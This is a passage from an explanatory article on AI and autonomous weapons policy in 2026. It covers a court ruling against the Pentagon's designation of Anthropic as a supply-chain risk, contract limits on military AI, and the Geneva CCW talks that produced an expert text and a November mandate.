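On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful. *Judge* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) quotes her finding that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government. She also found that they had no real basis to believe the company would sabotage its own model. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be unlikely if it suspected sabotage.

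Government lawyers had argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. That is a fair reason to be careful about suppliers, and also to doubt that the Pentagon could tell whether such a model was fit to choose targets.

The ruling concerned how the government punished Anthropic, so it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's terms. It may not end the designation either, because the Pentagon had made a separate one under a different statute. Anthropic's challenge to that one was still before the federal appeals court in Washington at the end of August. The government was also likely to appeal against Lin's decision. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, has insisted that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" despite a ruling in its favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms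 Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

### What a contract can add to the law

No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can change or waive. "Any lawful use" therefore allows the Pentagon to use a model in any weapon that the laws of war don't forbid. A contract can set a stricter limit, which the Pentagon can't remove without the supplier's agreement.

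That limit applies only to one company's product, as OpenAI's quick agreement showed. It also depends on the supplier finding out about a violation, which is difficult on a classified network. A civilian harmed by a forbidden use would generally have no right to enforce the contract.

Just Security points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. A drone that chooses its own targets while an operator can abort the attack is autonomous under the directive, but a contract that barred only "fully" autonomous weapons might allow it.

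Anthropic's restriction left the same gap as the law. If officers approved the targets that Claude helped identify in Iran, the restriction on fully autonomous weapons did not apply. A contract could cover targeting advice directly, for example by requiring the army to log every review, show officers the evidence behind each proposal and retest the software after an update. These terms would do more than a ban on autonomous weapons to protect someone wrongly listed as a fighter in a database, but a supplier would need a lot of bargaining power to get them.

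### The experts' text of September 2026

Countries that wanted a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to its first meeting on autonomous weapons the following May. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

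The main talks stayed in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus. The official date of adoption is Friday 4 September 2026, but delegates agreed to stop the official clock that evening and finished in the early hours of Saturday.

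The group settled on a description of lethal autonomous weapons after years of failing to agree on one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained it before the group adopted the report, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The description depends on what a system can do, not what its designers built it for. As in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if it finds its own targets within a category, but not if people have chosen a particular formation as its target.

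Because the chair emphasizes capability, a drone like the Altius might count as an autonomous weapon in the Geneva talks even while the Pentagon treats it as semi-autonomous. The Altius can apparently attack by itself but is set to wait for an operator.

Delegates disagreed much more about human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked whether people must always have direct control or oversight when a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether they can exercise control earlier and less directly. In March 2026 several states were still pressing for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute.

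The adopted text, as delegates quoted it, requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy's delegate said that people can exercise this control and judgment "directly or indirectly". Turkey put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

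A commander who sends a drone to hunt for radars along a coast could therefore argue that she exercised control by studying the area and setting a two-hour limit. This is close to the long-standing American view. Campaigners did get every major military power in the group to accept that the law requires some human control. Russia's delegate agreed that human control was important but said each state should decide what form it takes.

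Negotiators weakened the draft on the final day. The American and Russian delegations spent nearly 15 hours on revisions behind closed doors, The Washington Post reported, according to IANS. They removed a provision on ethics and requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the text lost its references to explainability, traceability, design and development. The draft now covers only the laws of war rather than all international law, so it offers less protection to people whose own police use such weapons.

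According to the same account, the two delegations also removed a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. This was the provision most relevant to targeting software, though its protection would have depended on what counted as a review, since an officer's 20-second look at a name could count as one. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* (2026), a reprint of an article from the German site heise, points out that without this requirement, the agreed elements do not cover the use of AI to select targets, as in Gaza.

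The chair said the text still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This requirement overlaps with predictability but is more open to dispute. France listed issues the group had not settled, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on weapons changing their own mission settings. The United States agreed that reviews of modified weapons needed more work.

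A commentator for the Lieber Institute thinks the report does little more than restate existing law. Delegates who accepted it would probably not have accepted much else. Austria said the result fell well below its expectations but still wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The November compromise

The CCW's members met again in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty and finishing within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. The table shows what the main participants wanted.

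| | Proposal | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to five more years of expert work, with no commitment to binding rules | Experts still need to clarify how existing law applies |
| Russia | More discussion in the CCW | Existing law is enough, and these weapons could reduce harm |
| The seven sponsors | A binding treaty | Technology is moving faster than diplomacy |
| Red Cross | A treaty banning unpredictable weapons and those that target people, with limits on the rest | Users can't reliably foresee or limit the effects |
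| Stop Killer Robots | A treaty banning weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, with limits on the rest | Machines should not make decisions to kill |

Other countries' positions were less clear. The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. But Germany told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol and would also accept a weaker outcome if everyone agreed to it. France had said in September that negotiations were one option. The Guardian counted China among the states open to a new protocol, although in September its delegate had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

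The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding, according to A News. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a word reported in English as "develop" or "elaborate". Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks, and that the American delegation had looked for wording everyone could accept.

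Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and campaigners called the result watered down. The new mandate does go further than the one from 2023, since the experts must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. But any member can still block the instrument in 2028, and by then armies will have had two more years to build these weapons into their plans.

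Counts of support for a treaty differ because they measure different things. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but a state can vote for the resolution and still prefer a voluntary instrument. According to Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 countries spoke in favor of a treaty during the November conference. The campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had counted 130 supporters in August, apparently by including countries that had declared their support elsewhere.

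These countries have another option under Article 8 of the CCW. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and a conference must follow if a majority of the 128 members, at least 65, agree. By September, 70 members had said they supported moving to negotiations, though some may not want to negotiate without the major military powers. The General Assembly could also start talks, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. A treaty from either forum would bind only the countries that joined, and unless it included a rule on targeting software, even those countries could still approve a machine's list of targets in seconds.
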